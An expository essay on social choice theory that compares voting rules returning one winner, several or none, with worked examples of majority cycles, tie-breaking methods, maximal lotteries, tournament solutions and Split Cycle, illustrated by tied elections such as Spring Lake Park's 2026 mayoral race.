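# One winner, several or none: what collective choice rules return and what each answer costs

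## What a voting rule takes in and what it may return

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn the votes, preferences or judgements of many people into a group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and its modern form largely to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked which of all possible voting methods meet given conditions. In this theory, a voting rule is a function that assigns a group decision to every combination of ballots that voters might cast.

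Theorists disagree about how many options a voting rule should return. Some hold that it should always name one winner, others that it should return every option tied for best, and others that it should accept every option that meets a standard, which may be none. On a fourth view, the logical constraints that define a right choice determine how many options are accepted, so anyone who wants a single winner has to add that as a requirement.

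### Ballots and profiles

Options are what voters choose among, such as candidates for an office, sites for a landfill or projects in a city budget. A ranked ballot lists them from best to worst. A strict ranking has no ties and is transitive, so a voter who places a above b and b above c also places a above c. Three options allow six such rankings and four allow 24, so the work of ranking grows quickly.

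On an approval ballot, a voter marks any number of options as acceptable. An option's approval score is the number of voters who mark it. Lackner and Maly (2020) observe in *Approval-Based Shortlisting* that bodies drawing up shortlists commonly use approval ballots because the full list of options is too long to rank.

Ranked ballots and approval ballots record different information, so neither can replace the other. A voter who ranks a over b over c may approve of a alone, of a and b, of all three, or of none, and a voter who approves of a and b has not said which is better. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic*, also consider a ballot that records both, a ranking with a line separating the approved options from the disapproved ones.

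A profile is the collection of all the ballots cast in one vote. It records who cast which ballot, but for most purposes we only need to know how many voters cast each kind of ballot. The examples below assume that voters report their opinions honestly, which is a substantial assumption.

### Fifteen voters and a cycle

The natural way to compare two options on ranked ballots is to count how many voters place each above the other, ignoring all other options. This is called pairwise majority. When there are only two options, it picks a winner unless they tie, but with three it may not pick one, as a small election from Camps and colleagues shows.

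| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c |
| 5 | b, c, a |
| 4 | c, a, b |

The six voters in the top row rank a above b. So do the four in the bottom row, although they rank c first. That means 10 voters prefer a to b, and the other 5 prefer b to a. The other two comparisons work the same way.

| Comparison | For the first option | For the second option |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 |
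| b against c | 6 + 5 = 11 | 4 |
| c against a | 5 + 4 = 9 | 6 |

So majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is called a majority cycle. Each of the fifteen voters has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences are not transitive. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. If it picks a, nine voters prefer c; if it picks b, ten prefer a; and if it picks c, eleven prefer b.

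Condorcet published the discovery in 1785. The usual textbook example divides the electorate into thirds, but a cycle can occur without equal blocs. In the fifteen-voter election, the three blocs have different sizes, and none of the pairwise counts is close to a draw for a group so small. The cycle would also occur with fifteen million voters in the same proportions.

Pairwise majority gives a clear verdict when there is a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option, or a Condorcet loser, an option that a majority ranks below each other option. The fifteen-voter election has neither, since each of its options wins one comparison and loses one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with both, in which 21 voters rank four candidates: 3 voters rank them A, B, C, D; 5 rank them A, C, B, D; 7 rank them B, D, C, A; and 6 rank them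 C, B, D, A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A is the Condorcet loser, with 13 voters against it in every comparison, although it has the most first-place rankings.

### Equal treatment of voters and of options

Much of the argument about single winners depends on two fairness conditions. One is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same when voters swap ballots. If a voter from the bloc of six and a voter from the bloc of five exchange ballots, the table still shows 6, 5, 4, so an anonymous rule must return the same result. A rule that always adopts one particular voter's favourite is not anonymous.

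Neutrality is the matching condition for options. If the options are renamed, the result must be renamed in the same way. For example, if a and b are swapped on every ballot, a neutral rule that had returned a must now return b. A two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo is not neutral, because one side needs more votes than the other. This is not always a defect, since a rule may favor one option on purpose, as the presumption of innocence favors acquittal.

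Even the case of two voters with opposite rankings of two options suggests that anonymity and neutrality together can make a tie unavoidable, though both seem like modest requirements.

### What a rule may return

A resolute rule returns exactly one option for every profile. A set-valued rule returns a set of one or more options. A variable-number rule may return any number of options, including none. With three options, a resolute rule has three possible results, a set-valued rule has seven, and a variable-number rule has eight, including the empty set. With m options, the numbers are m, 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 and 2<sup>m</sup>.

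These properties describe what a rule can do across all profiles, not a single result. Plurality rule, which picks the option with the most first places, returns only a in the fifteen-voter election, since a has six first places against five and four. But plurality is not resolute. If one voter moves from the last bloc to the middle one, the blocs number 6, 6 and 3, and plurality returns both a and b. Making it resolute requires a way of breaking the tie, such as alphabetical order, but that order is not neutral.

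The original fifteen ballots can also produce several winners, or none, under other familiar rules. With three options, Borda's method gives two points for a first place, one for a second and nothing for a third. Option a scores 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16, option b scores 5 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 16, and option c scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, so the Borda count returns both a and b. Under a quota rule, each voter names one option, and every option that reaches a fixed share of the votes wins. If the quota is more than half, an option needs eight votes, and none wins. If the quota is one third, an option needs five votes, and a and b both win.

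*Voting Methods* says that an important problem with quota rules is that they fail to identify a winner in some elections. This is surely a problem when filling an office, but it is much less clear that it is a problem in general. Lackner and Maly build their account of shortlisting on rules that may return nobody or everybody. One of their examples has ten voters and eight candidates, whose approval scores are 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0. A rule that selects the candidates with the highest score returns the two with 10. A rule that selects everyone approved by more than half the voters returns five candidates. Both rules include the two candidates with 10, so no one has to choose between them.

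Lackner and Maly turn this into a formal requirement: candidates with equal scores must either all win or all lose. They argue that breaking ties is usually arbitrary and unfair, and that it is unnecessary when the number of winners can vary. No rule with a fixed number of winners can meet the requirement on every profile. If the eight candidates were competing for one seat, one of the two candidates with a score of 10 would have to lose to the other despite having the same support.

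### What two winners can mean

When a voting rule returns two names, the mathematics does not determine what happens next. The two may be tied, with one still to be eliminated. They may form a shortlist from which someone will choose later, or both may have won. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) says that much of the literature on set-valued rules treats the set as a tie or a group of options awaiting further resolution. In the paper's own model, the set itself is the outcome.

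The difference changes what voters should want. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, consider how someone who prefers x to y should rank x alone, y alone, and the set containing both. They find that the answer depends on how one interprets the set. Four of their cases are enough here.

| What the set {x, y} stands for | How someone who prefers x to y ranks the outcomes |
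|---|---|
| Chance will pick one of the two | {x}, then {x, y}, then {y} |
| The person will pick one of the two later | {x} and {x, y} level, then {y} |
| Both will happen, and both are welcome | {x, y}, then {x}, then {y} |
| Both will happen, and neither is welcome | {x}, then {y}, then {x, y} |

The pair moves from the top of the order to the bottom even though the person still thinks x is better than y. The case of later choice needs care when applied to voting, because it assumes that the person who ranks the sets will also make the final selection and cares only about the result. A voter facing a shortlist usually has just one vote among many in the next round, and so has reason to worry that y might be selected.

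In November 2026 the two candidates for mayor of Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, tied with 1,401 votes each, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*. "Most votes wins" had returned two winners for an office that holds one, so the count had failed to do what the election was for, and state law required officials to draw lots. The incumbent, Robert Nelson, won the drawing. His opponent, Halyn Roth, then successfully challenged a ballot counted for Nelson and won on the recount. *Judge dismisses legal challenge in Spring Lake Park mayor election* (MPR News, 2026) reports that on December 3 a judge dismissed Nelson's complaint on technical and jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether the ballot was valid.

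If the law had called a second election between Nelson and Roth, their two names would have been a shortlist. An employer's interview list is also a shortlist. The employer screens applicants on their records and invites the promising ones, and the screening has worked if it leaves two names. With only one name, the employer would have little left to decide at the interview, and with none, would probably have to advertise again. The applicants on a shortlist need not have equally good records. One may have a much better record than the other and still lose the job at the interview.

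Elkind, Han and Xia (2026), in *Shortlisting*, argue that a good shortlist also differs in kind from a good set of final winners. In their example, there are four voters and five equally priced projects, A to E. Four projects will be shortlisted, and a later vote will fund two of them. Each voter has a different favourite among A, B, C and D, and all four put E second. If the shortlist were the final result, A, B, C and D would be the obvious selection, because every voter would get a favourite. But funding any two of these leaves two voters with neither of their top two choices. Those voters are half the electorate, so they could fairly claim one of the two funded places, and both would use it for E. Elkind and colleagues apply a standard known as the core, under which a result is acceptable only if no group of voters could all do better with its own share of the places. Every pair that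 meets this standard includes E, so a shortlist of A, B, C and D leaves the later vote with no acceptable pair.

The National Baseball Hall of Fame in the United States can admit several winners from one election. Under its *BBWAA Election Rules*, members of the Baseball Writers' Association of America may each vote for up to ten retired players whom they consider worthy, and any player named on at least 75% of the ballots is elected. In the 2026 election 425 writers returned ballots, so election required 319 votes. The Hall's *Carlos Beltrán, Andruw Jones Elected to Hall of Fame by BBWAA* (2026) gives 358 votes for Beltrán and 333 for Jones. Both were elected even though they were not tied, and the 25-vote gap between them did not affect the result. Chase Utley, third with 251 votes, was not elected.

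The same rule can elect nobody. In 2021 a player needed 301 of 401 votes, and the leading candidate, the pitcher Curt Schilling, received 285. Those votes would have won him an office under plurality rule. Instead, the Hall elected no one from the writers' ballot, for the ninth time in 77 years of voting (National Baseball Hall of Fame, *2021 BBWAA voting results yield no electees*, 2021). Electing no one was still an answer, because the writers were voting on who was worthy of election and no player had persuaded three quarters of them.

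## The view that a rule should always name one winner

Supporters of resolute rules, which always name one winner, hold that the voting rule should make the whole decision. A city has only one mayor, so if the rule returns two names, someone else still has to choose between them. A city also cannot easily leave the office empty for a year, whereas the Baseball Hall of Fame can elect no one in a given year.

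### Why the rule should finish the decision

The practical argument is that many settings do not allow ties, as Xia (2022) observes in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, so a group in such a setting has to use a resolute rule. This applies to choosing actions as well as filling offices. If a school board splits evenly on closing a school, the school stays open, and the members who wanted that have won. The default of keeping the school open served as a tie-breaker, though perhaps nobody had written it down or agreed to it. Bubboloni and Gori (2019), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, conclude that a committee that adopts a set-valued rule but needs one outcome must also agree on how to break ties.

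It matters whether a group agrees on a tie-breaker before the vote, when nobody knows whom it will help, or afterwards, when whoever chooses the method is really choosing the winner. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) formalises this worry by modelling a chair who decides which pairs of options a committee votes on, and who may rank a pair as she likes when the vote on it is indecisive. The paper proves that a chair who wants no regrets must never settle such a pair against her own preference. This result is unsurprising, but it is a good reason not to let the chair break ties.

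In Spring Lake Park, the law on drawing lots kept city officials from picking a method to suit a candidate, but they still had to judge a disputed ballot in the recount. According to MPR News' *Spring Lake Park Mayor decision could be taken to court* (2026), the ballot had a clear pen mark in the oval for Robert Nelson and a small dot in the oval for Halyn Roth. The city administrator advised the council, which acts as the canvassing board, to count it for Nelson. The council voted 3 to 1 against doing so, with Nelson abstaining, and Roth won by one vote. One member of the majority said the mark for Nelson was less distinct than the voter's marks in other races. That reading may have been sound, but the members knew which candidate each reading would elect. No tie-breaking rule could have prevented this, because the dispute was over what the votes were.

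Another argument for always naming one winner is clarity, since a voter's own ranking is then enough to tell whether a change in the result is a gain or a loss for that voter. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) can therefore define a profitable lie simply as a false ballot that produces a winner the voter prefers to the original one. This definition does not work for sets of winners until someone specifies how to interpret a set. When the paper turns to rules that can return ties, it breaks them with a fixed order of the candidates and requires its results to hold for every such order. Even so, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial resolute rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a lie.

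### Breaking a tie of five to five

A group that wants one winner can keep a familiar set-valued rule and add a tie-breaker, which takes the ballots and the set of tied options and returns one option from that set. The combination is a resolute refinement of the original rule, and it changes nothing in elections that already had a single winner. Xia points out that we can regard every resolute rule as a tie-breaker applied to a rule that always returns all the options. In that case the tie-breaker decides every election, whereas it decides very few if the original rule rarely produces ties.

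Requiring a single winner does almost no harm under majority rule with two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every profile, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the last condition: if some voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and a tie breaks in its favour. May's rule allows ties. A resolute refinement, which always names one winner, differs from May's rule only when there is a tie, and a single voter changing sides would have broken that tie anyway.

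Suppose that ten committee members vote by plurality, five for a and five for b.

The committee might have adopted an agenda order, a ranking of the options fixed before the vote. If a stands above b in that order, a wins the tie. It would still win if all ten members switched sides, since the count would still be five to five, so the method is not neutral. The method is easy to run and nobody can influence the order on the day, but b loses every tie with a. Sometimes the group wants this bias. A committee that puts the status quo at the top of its agenda order requires a majority for any change, and Bubboloni and Gori mention hiring committees that deliberately give women an advantage over men. Alphabetical order is harder to defend, at least when the options are people.

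Instead the committee could name one member in advance, say Ann, and let her ballot settle ties. If the vote is five to five and Ann voted for a, then a wins. If she had exchanged ballots with a colleague who voted for b, then b would win, although the count would still be five to five. The method treats the options alike, but it gives up anonymity because the result can depend on which ballot is Ann's. Her privilege is modest, because she fills in her ballot before she knows whether it will decide anything. A theorem of Bubboloni and Gori implies that giving one member a special status is enough to make any anonymous and neutral rule resolute while still treating all the options alike and all the other members alike.

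A chair's casting vote resembles Ann's ballot, but the chair votes after seeing the tie. If she is one of the ten, she votes twice. If she is an eleventh person who otherwise does not vote, she alone picks the winner. Either way, the tied option she prefers wins, so both sides have good reason to lobby her before she breaks the tie. Unlike an alphabetical list, though, she can listen to the arguments and give reasons for her choice. This may be acceptable in a committee that already trusts its chair with more influence than its other members. In a public election, it would come close to letting an official appoint the winner, which fixed procedures are meant to prevent.

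Drawing lots gives a and b an equal chance. According to *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016), one advantage of random tie-breaking is that it favors no particular candidate or voter. Voting systems that need a single outcome typically break ties at random, according to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020). The drawback is that the winner has no better claim than the loser. The five members whose option is rejected can be told only that the other name was drawn.

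In a runoff, the committee votes again on a and b alone. The same ten people will tie again unless somebody changes sides or stays away. A runoff is more useful when other options received votes in the first round. If two additional members had voted for c, plurality would still return a and b, with five votes each against two for c. If both new members preferred b to a, b would win the runoff by 7 to 5, and if they disagreed, the runoff would end at 6 to 6. A runoff favours the option with more support among those whose first choice has been eliminated, and in a public election also the side that is better at bringing its supporters back to the polls. It requires a second vote, and another tie-breaker in case that vote is also tied.

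Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, is sceptical of second contests. He gives the example of Wimbledon, which introduced a short playoff at 12–12 in the final set after John Isner and Nicolas Mahut played one to 70–68 in 2010. Feys argues that this only moved the arbitrariness, because the score up to that point does not determine who wins the playoff. This criticism seems too harsh for elections. The weather may well decide a second vote, but the vote can also reveal preferences that the first one missed, such as whether the supporters of c prefer a or b.

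Feys observes more generally that practical systems use all the relevant information before they resort to chance. Football leagues compare goal difference, then goals scored, then the results between the tied teams, then fair-play points, and only then draw lots. Chess tournaments work through a similar list. Feys proves that when the record is perfectly symmetric between two competitors, any method that separates them must use something outside the record, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order. The sensible design is therefore to look for a relevant difference first and to fix in advance what happens if there is none.

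### Exact ties in election law

Scottish council elections, which use a ranked ballot to fill several seats, follow this pattern. Officials count in stages, transferring votes from candidates who have more than they need and from those who have been excluded. In its guidance for the 2022 count, the Electoral Management Board for Scotland tells returning officers that when two candidates tie for election, the one with more votes at the most recent earlier stage takes the seat. When candidates due for exclusion have been level at every stage, the returning officer decides by lot which is excluded first. Elections to the United Kingdom Parliament have no earlier stages, so the returning officer draws lots at once and treats the winner of the draw as having one more vote.

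American states have no common rule for breaking ties. Sanders cites a 2014 count by the Washington Post in which 35 states used some form of lot and 14 held a new election. Idaho requires a coin toss. In Gila Bend, Arizona, two candidates for the town council received 67 votes each in 2026 and drew cards for the seat, as WPXI's *Election tie decided by playing cards* (2026) reports.

A random draw in Virginia decided whether Republicans would hold a majority in the House of Delegates. In the first count for one seat in November 2017, the Republican David Yancey led the Democrat Shelly Simonds by ten votes, but a recount put Simonds ahead by one. Republicans then challenged a single ballot, and counting it left each candidate with 11,608 votes, according to The Hill's *Republican wins Virginia seat that ended in a tie*. In January 2018 the chairman of the state elections board drew a film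 canister from a ceramic bowl and found Yancey's name in it. Reuters reported that the draw gave Republicans a majority of 51 to 49, and with it the power to choose the speaker and the committee chairmen. If Simonds's name had been drawn, the chamber would have been split 50 to 50.

The draw did not have to settle the election. The Christian Science Monitor's *Republican wins drawing in Virginia to decide political majority of House* explains that the loser could ask for a second recount or ask the House itself to pick a winner. Yancey had turned down Simonds's proposal that both accept the name drawn. An appeal to the House would have let politicians with an obvious interest in the seat decide who held it, a problem that drawing a name from a bowl avoids.

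Nelson, who won the draw that settled Spring Lake Park's tied mayoral race, called the method "flawed" and compared it to something from the 1800s, though he had no replacement to suggest. Roth, who lost, thought it "fair as far as it could be" but told frustrated residents to ask their legislators for a change, according to MPR News' *Spring Lake Park mayor wins tied race by drawing. Challenger seeks recount* (2026).

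### Returning a lottery

In all these cases chance enters after the rule has returned a tie. Chance can also be built into the rule, which then returns a lottery that assigns each option a probability of winning, and officials make the draw. This partly avoids the choice between favouring a candidate and favouring a voter. If two voters exchange ballots, the probabilities stay the same, and if two options exchange names, they exchange probabilities. The draw picks exactly one option, but voters and options are treated equally only before it takes place. Two draws from the same ballots may also elect different people, so such a rule is not resolute in the strict sense.

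The best-known rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. It gives a and b an equal chance in the five-to-five committee. But it also randomises when there is no need to: if nine members want a and one wants b, b still has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

Maximal lotteries avoid this. Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) defines them using majority margins. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If one option is drawn from a lottery p and another, independently, from a lottery q, the expected margin of p over q is the sum, over all pairs of options x and y, of p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y). A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin is at least zero against every lottery q. This means that,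 on average, at least as many voters prefer the option drawn from p to the one drawn from q as prefer the reverse.

*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) presents the same idea as a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a lottery over the candidates. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in this game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) notes that there is only one when the number of voters is odd.

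In the even three-way cycle, one voter holds each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1, a margin of 1. The lottery picks a, b and c with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c). We only need to test it against each option chosen for certain, because its margin against any other lottery is an average of those three results.

| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
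|---|---|
| a for certain | p(c) − p(b) |
| b for certain | p(a) − p(c) |
| c for certain | p(b) − p(a) |

None of these may be negative, so p(c) is at least p(b), p(b) is at least p(a), and p(a) is at least p(c). This is possible only if all three are equal, so the maximal lottery gives each option one third.

The probabilities differ in an uneven cycle. In the fifteen-voter election described earlier, a beats b by a margin of 5, b beats c by 7, and c beats a by 3. The same calculation gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

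| Option | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6/15 | 7/15 |
| b | 5/15 | 3/15 |
| c | 4/15 | 5/15 |

Option c has fewer first places than b but a better chance of winning the maximal lottery, because c beats a, the most likely winner, while b loses to a.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1, so the committee that splits nine to one gets a. If the committee ties five to five, every lottery over a and b is maximal, and it must also require equal treatment to arrive at a fair coin.

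Brandl and colleagues have another argument for maximal lotteries that does not depend on ties. They ask for two kinds of consistency. First, if two separate electorates would both choose a certain lottery, the combined electorate should be able to choose it too. Second, adding a near-copy of one option should not change the chances of the others. Suppose a and b each have a one-half chance, and someone proposes b′, which every voter ranks next to b, with two thirds preferring b to b′. Then a should keep its half, while b gets a third and b′ a sixth. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under some background conditions, no rule that returns plain sets of options meets both demands, and the only rule for lotteries that does is the one that returns the maximal lotteries.

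A new option that is not a near-copy of an existing one can still change the other options' chances of winning. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the less popular option has no chance. Adding a third option creates a cycle in which each option beats one other by two votes to one, and the former loser's chance rises to one third.

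The obvious objection to choosing by lottery is that chance should not decide an important matter. Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would regard a lottery for the presidency of the United States as a failure of deliberative democracy. Their main reply is that maximal lotteries leave something to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, which seems to be uncommon in political elections. They cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. This reply is weaker when there are many options, because in simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with fifty. Brandl and colleagues also suggest keeping lotteries for small decisions that recur, such as where colleagues have lunch, because luck evens out over many draws. If the options are divisible, a group can treat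 the probabilities as shares of time or money instead of holding a draw.

The objection has little force when two candidates are exactly tied. The votes give no reason to prefer either one, so any other way of choosing between them would also rest on something besides the votes, and drawing lots is at least hard to rig and favours neither candidate. The objection has more force against a lottery over a cycle. In the fifteen-voter election, a loses its one comparison by 3, while b loses by 5 and c by 7. Someone who takes the smallest defeat as a reason to choose a will find it odd that the maximal lottery elects b or c with a probability of 8/15.

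## The view that a rule should return every option tied for best

Supporters of set-valued rules hold that a voting rule should narrow the options only as far as the ballots justify. It should return one option if that option alone is best, or all of them if two or three tie. After a tie, the group should choose openly among the tied options by some other method.

### Leaving the last step visible

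In the even three-way cycle described earlier, each option is ranked first, second and third once each, and each wins one comparison 2 to 1 and loses the other 2 to 1. Holliday, Norman and colleagues point out in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) that a rule has to return all three options here if it treats voters alike and options alike. The group can still pick option a, but it needs a reason from outside the ballots.

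People who want a single winner can accept this and announce a tie-breaker in advance. They mainly lose clarity about who or what made the decision. If Minnesota broke ties alphabetically, the mayoral count in Spring Lake Park would have returned one name, Nelson, and anyone who saw the totals of 1,401 each would have known that he won by alphabetical order. Rules that compare options in pairs are harder to follow, and some may need to break a tie several steps before the end. Only someone who repeated the count would then learn that alphabetical order had decided the election. If the rule returned the tied options instead, everyone would know there was a tie.

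Returning a set also lets each group choose how to break the tie. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, suggest choosing at random when a decision cannot wait, or holding a runoff that additional voters may join. A hiring committee might prefer to interview the remaining candidates again. No single method suits all these groups, which is a reason not to build one into the rule.

A more theoretical argument is that a rule can exclude too many options. Holliday and Pacuit concede that their rule leaves slightly more to chance than some of its rivals, but they think the rivals sometimes exclude options for bad reasons. Under two of them, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path, an option can lose because additional voters turn out and rank it first. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, describes a general trade-off between narrowing the result and choosing consistently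 from one election to the next. A rule that excludes fewer options may, for example, satisfy expansion consistency, under which an option chosen from each of two lists is also chosen from the combined list. Voters can also have less reason to lie on their ballots when they are uncertain about the final choice.

### Three rules that ignore the size of a majority

When the number of voters is odd and everyone submits a strict ranking, every pairwise comparison has a winner. Theorists call the list of these results a tournament, as in a sport where every team plays every other. Many set-valued rules use only this list, so a win by one vote counts as much as a win by a million. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein give an example with five options for which three of the best-known rules return different sets.

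| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d |
| b | c, d | a, e |
| c | d, e | a, b |
| d | a, e | b, c |
| e | b | a, c, d |

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that ballots can produce any pattern of this kind. To make a beat b, he used two voters. The first ranks a first, b second and the other options below them in some order. The second ranks those other options in the reverse order, followed by a and then b. These two voters cancel out in every comparison except a against b, which a wins by 2. Adding such a pair for each of the ten comparisons produces the whole table with 20 voters.

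The top cycle is the smallest set in which every member beats every option outside it. To find it, we can start with the option that has the most wins and keep adding any option that beats a member of the set. Here a has the most wins, with three, but it loses to d, so d joins. Then b and c join because they beat d, and e joins because it beats b, so the top cycle contains all five options. Equivalently, an option belongs to the top cycle if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins. Even e, which wins only once, can reach option a, because e beats b, b beats d and d beats a.

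A chain of wins is a weak reason to return an option. The top cycle can include an option that every voter ranks below another. Suppose three voters rank four options a > x > b > c, b > c > a > x, and c > a > x > b. All three prefer a to x. But x beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 2 to 1, so a chain of wins leads from x to every other option, and x belongs to the top cycle.

The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. In the three-voter example, a covers x because x beats only b, while a beats both x and b. The uncovered set is therefore a, b and c, which leaves x out. In the five-option example, a covers e in the same way, and the uncovered set is a, b, c and d.

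The uncovered set also consists of the options that can reach every other option by a chain of at most two steps, whereas e needs three to reach a. Brandt and colleagues report that it is the most inclusive rule that uses only the list of pairwise winners and never returns an option that all voters rank below the same alternative.

The bipartisan set is smaller still in this example. It contains every option that the maximal lottery described earlier would give a positive probability if every win counted as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever the margin.

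Every tournament has exactly one such lottery. In the five-option example, it gives a, b and d one third each, as we can check by testing it against each option.

| Opponent | Result for a | Result for b | Result for d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| b | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1/3 |
| d | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1/3 |

None of the averages is negative, so the lottery is maximal and the bipartisan set is a, b and d. The rule returns only the set because the probabilities don't reliably measure how strong the options are.

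In the fifteen-voter election, each option beats one of the others and can reach the remaining one in two steps, so the top cycle and the uncovered set contain all three. The bipartisan set also contains all three, because the lottery gives each option a probability of one third. These rules therefore return the same result for the fifteen-voter election as for the even cycle, although the majorities in the fifteen-voter election were 10, 11 and 9.

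### Split Cycle

The minimax method uses the size of the majorities by choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is option a in the fifteen-voter election. It is reasonable with three options but can fail badly with four. In an example adapted from Holliday and Pacuit, a, b and c form a cycle in which each win has a margin of 3, and all three beat d by 1. Minimax elects d because its worst defeat is by only 1, although d loses to every other option. The cycle gives us a reason to doubt the wins of a, b and c over one another, but not their wins over d.

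Split Cycle, the rule that Holliday and Pacuit propose, avoids this mistake by looking at each cycle separately. It has two steps:

1. In each cycle, find the win or wins with the smallest margin.
2. After checking every cycle, discard all of those wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and the rule returns every option that has no defeat.

The fifteen-voter election has one cycle, with margins of 5 for a over b, 7 for b over c and 3 for c over a. Split Cycle discards c's win over a, the smallest of the three. Since b still loses to a, and c still loses to b, the rule returns only a. In the four-option example, it discards all three wins in the cycle because they are equally small. It keeps the three wins over d, which belongs to no cycle, and returns a, b and c.

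In the first result, a wins even though a majority prefers c to a, because the majorities against b and c are larger. Holliday and Pacuit argue that a cycle should raise the margin an option needs to defeat another, but only as far as necessary to remove the inconsistency. Here c's margin of 3 over a is no longer enough, but the other two margins, 5 and 7, still are.

Split Cycle always returns at least one option. Suppose every option were defeated. We could start with any option, move to one that defeats it, then to one that defeats that, and so on. Since there are finitely many options, we would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle made up entirely of defeats. But the rule discards the smallest win in every cycle, so no such cycle can exist.

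It can return several options even when all the margins differ. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (Holliday, Mossé and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four options. The margin between a and b is smaller than the five shown here and does not affect the result.

| Win | Margin | What Split Cycle does with it |
|---|---|---|
| d over a | 12 | Keeps it |
| a over c | 10 | Keeps it |
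| b over c | 8 | Keeps it |
| c over d | 6 | Discards it: smallest in the cycle d, a, c |
| d over b | 4 | Discards it: smallest in the cycle d, b, c |

Options b and d have no defeats under Split Cycle, so it returns both. Ranked Pairs returns only d, and Beat Path returns only b. Ranked Pairs accepts pairwise wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It skips c over d but accepts d over b, so d wins.

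Beat Path compares chains of wins and measures each chain by its smallest margin. The chain from b to c to d has strength 6, while the strongest chain from d to b is the direct win of 4, so b wins. Holliday and Pacuit object to this kind of reasoning. They think an option should be able to eliminate d only if a majority prefers it to d, and here a majority prefers d to b.

Ranked Pairs and Beat Path always choose from the options that Split Cycle returns, so Holliday and Pacuit present Split Cycle as a kind of compromise between the two. This is a good argument for returning both b and d, because two careful methods choose differently between them, and a group that adopted only one method might never notice.

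A group can also use the ballots to break the tie. Simple Stable Voting, another method that Holliday and colleagues study, goes through the comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest and elects the first option that would win if its opponent dropped out. In the example, it elects d. Its inventors conjectured that, when no two margins are equal, its winner is always one of the options that Split Cycle returns. The paper proves this for up to six options and uses a computer search to find a counterexample with seven.

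Split Cycle relies on differences between margins to exclude options. In the five-option example with McGarvey's 20 voters, every win has a margin of 2 and belongs to some cycle. The rule therefore discards all ten wins and returns all five options, whereas the uncovered set and the bipartisan set still exclude at least one.

| Rule | Fifteen-voter election | Five options, every margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
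| Top cycle | a, b, c | a, b, c, d, e |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c | a, b, c, d |
| Bipartisan set | a, b, c | a, b, d |
| Split Cycle | a | a, b, c, d, e |

### When the set contains everything

The main objection to set-valued rules is that when the set is large, the tie-breaker determines nearly the whole outcome. In the extreme case, a rule that returned every option in every election would be perfectly fair to voters and options but useless. Seedig, who is sympathetic to these rules, agrees that when few options are left out, "not much of a choice has been made". Nicolaus Tideman, who invented Ranked Pairs, complained that a close relative of the top cycle was "only half a voting rule" because it does nothing to resolve cycles.

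Mathematical results make the objection look very strong. They usually assume a uniformly random tournament, in which a fair coin decides each pairwise comparison independently. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, trace this research to John Moon and Leo Moser, who showed in 1962 that the top cycle of a large random tournament almost always contains every option.

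The top cycle excludes an option only if every option in some group beats every option outside it. With ten options, this most often happens when one option beats the other nine or loses to all of them. The probabilities for all possible groups add up to about 4%, so the top cycle contains all ten options at least 95% of the time. With twenty options, the probability that it excludes any is less than one in 10,000.

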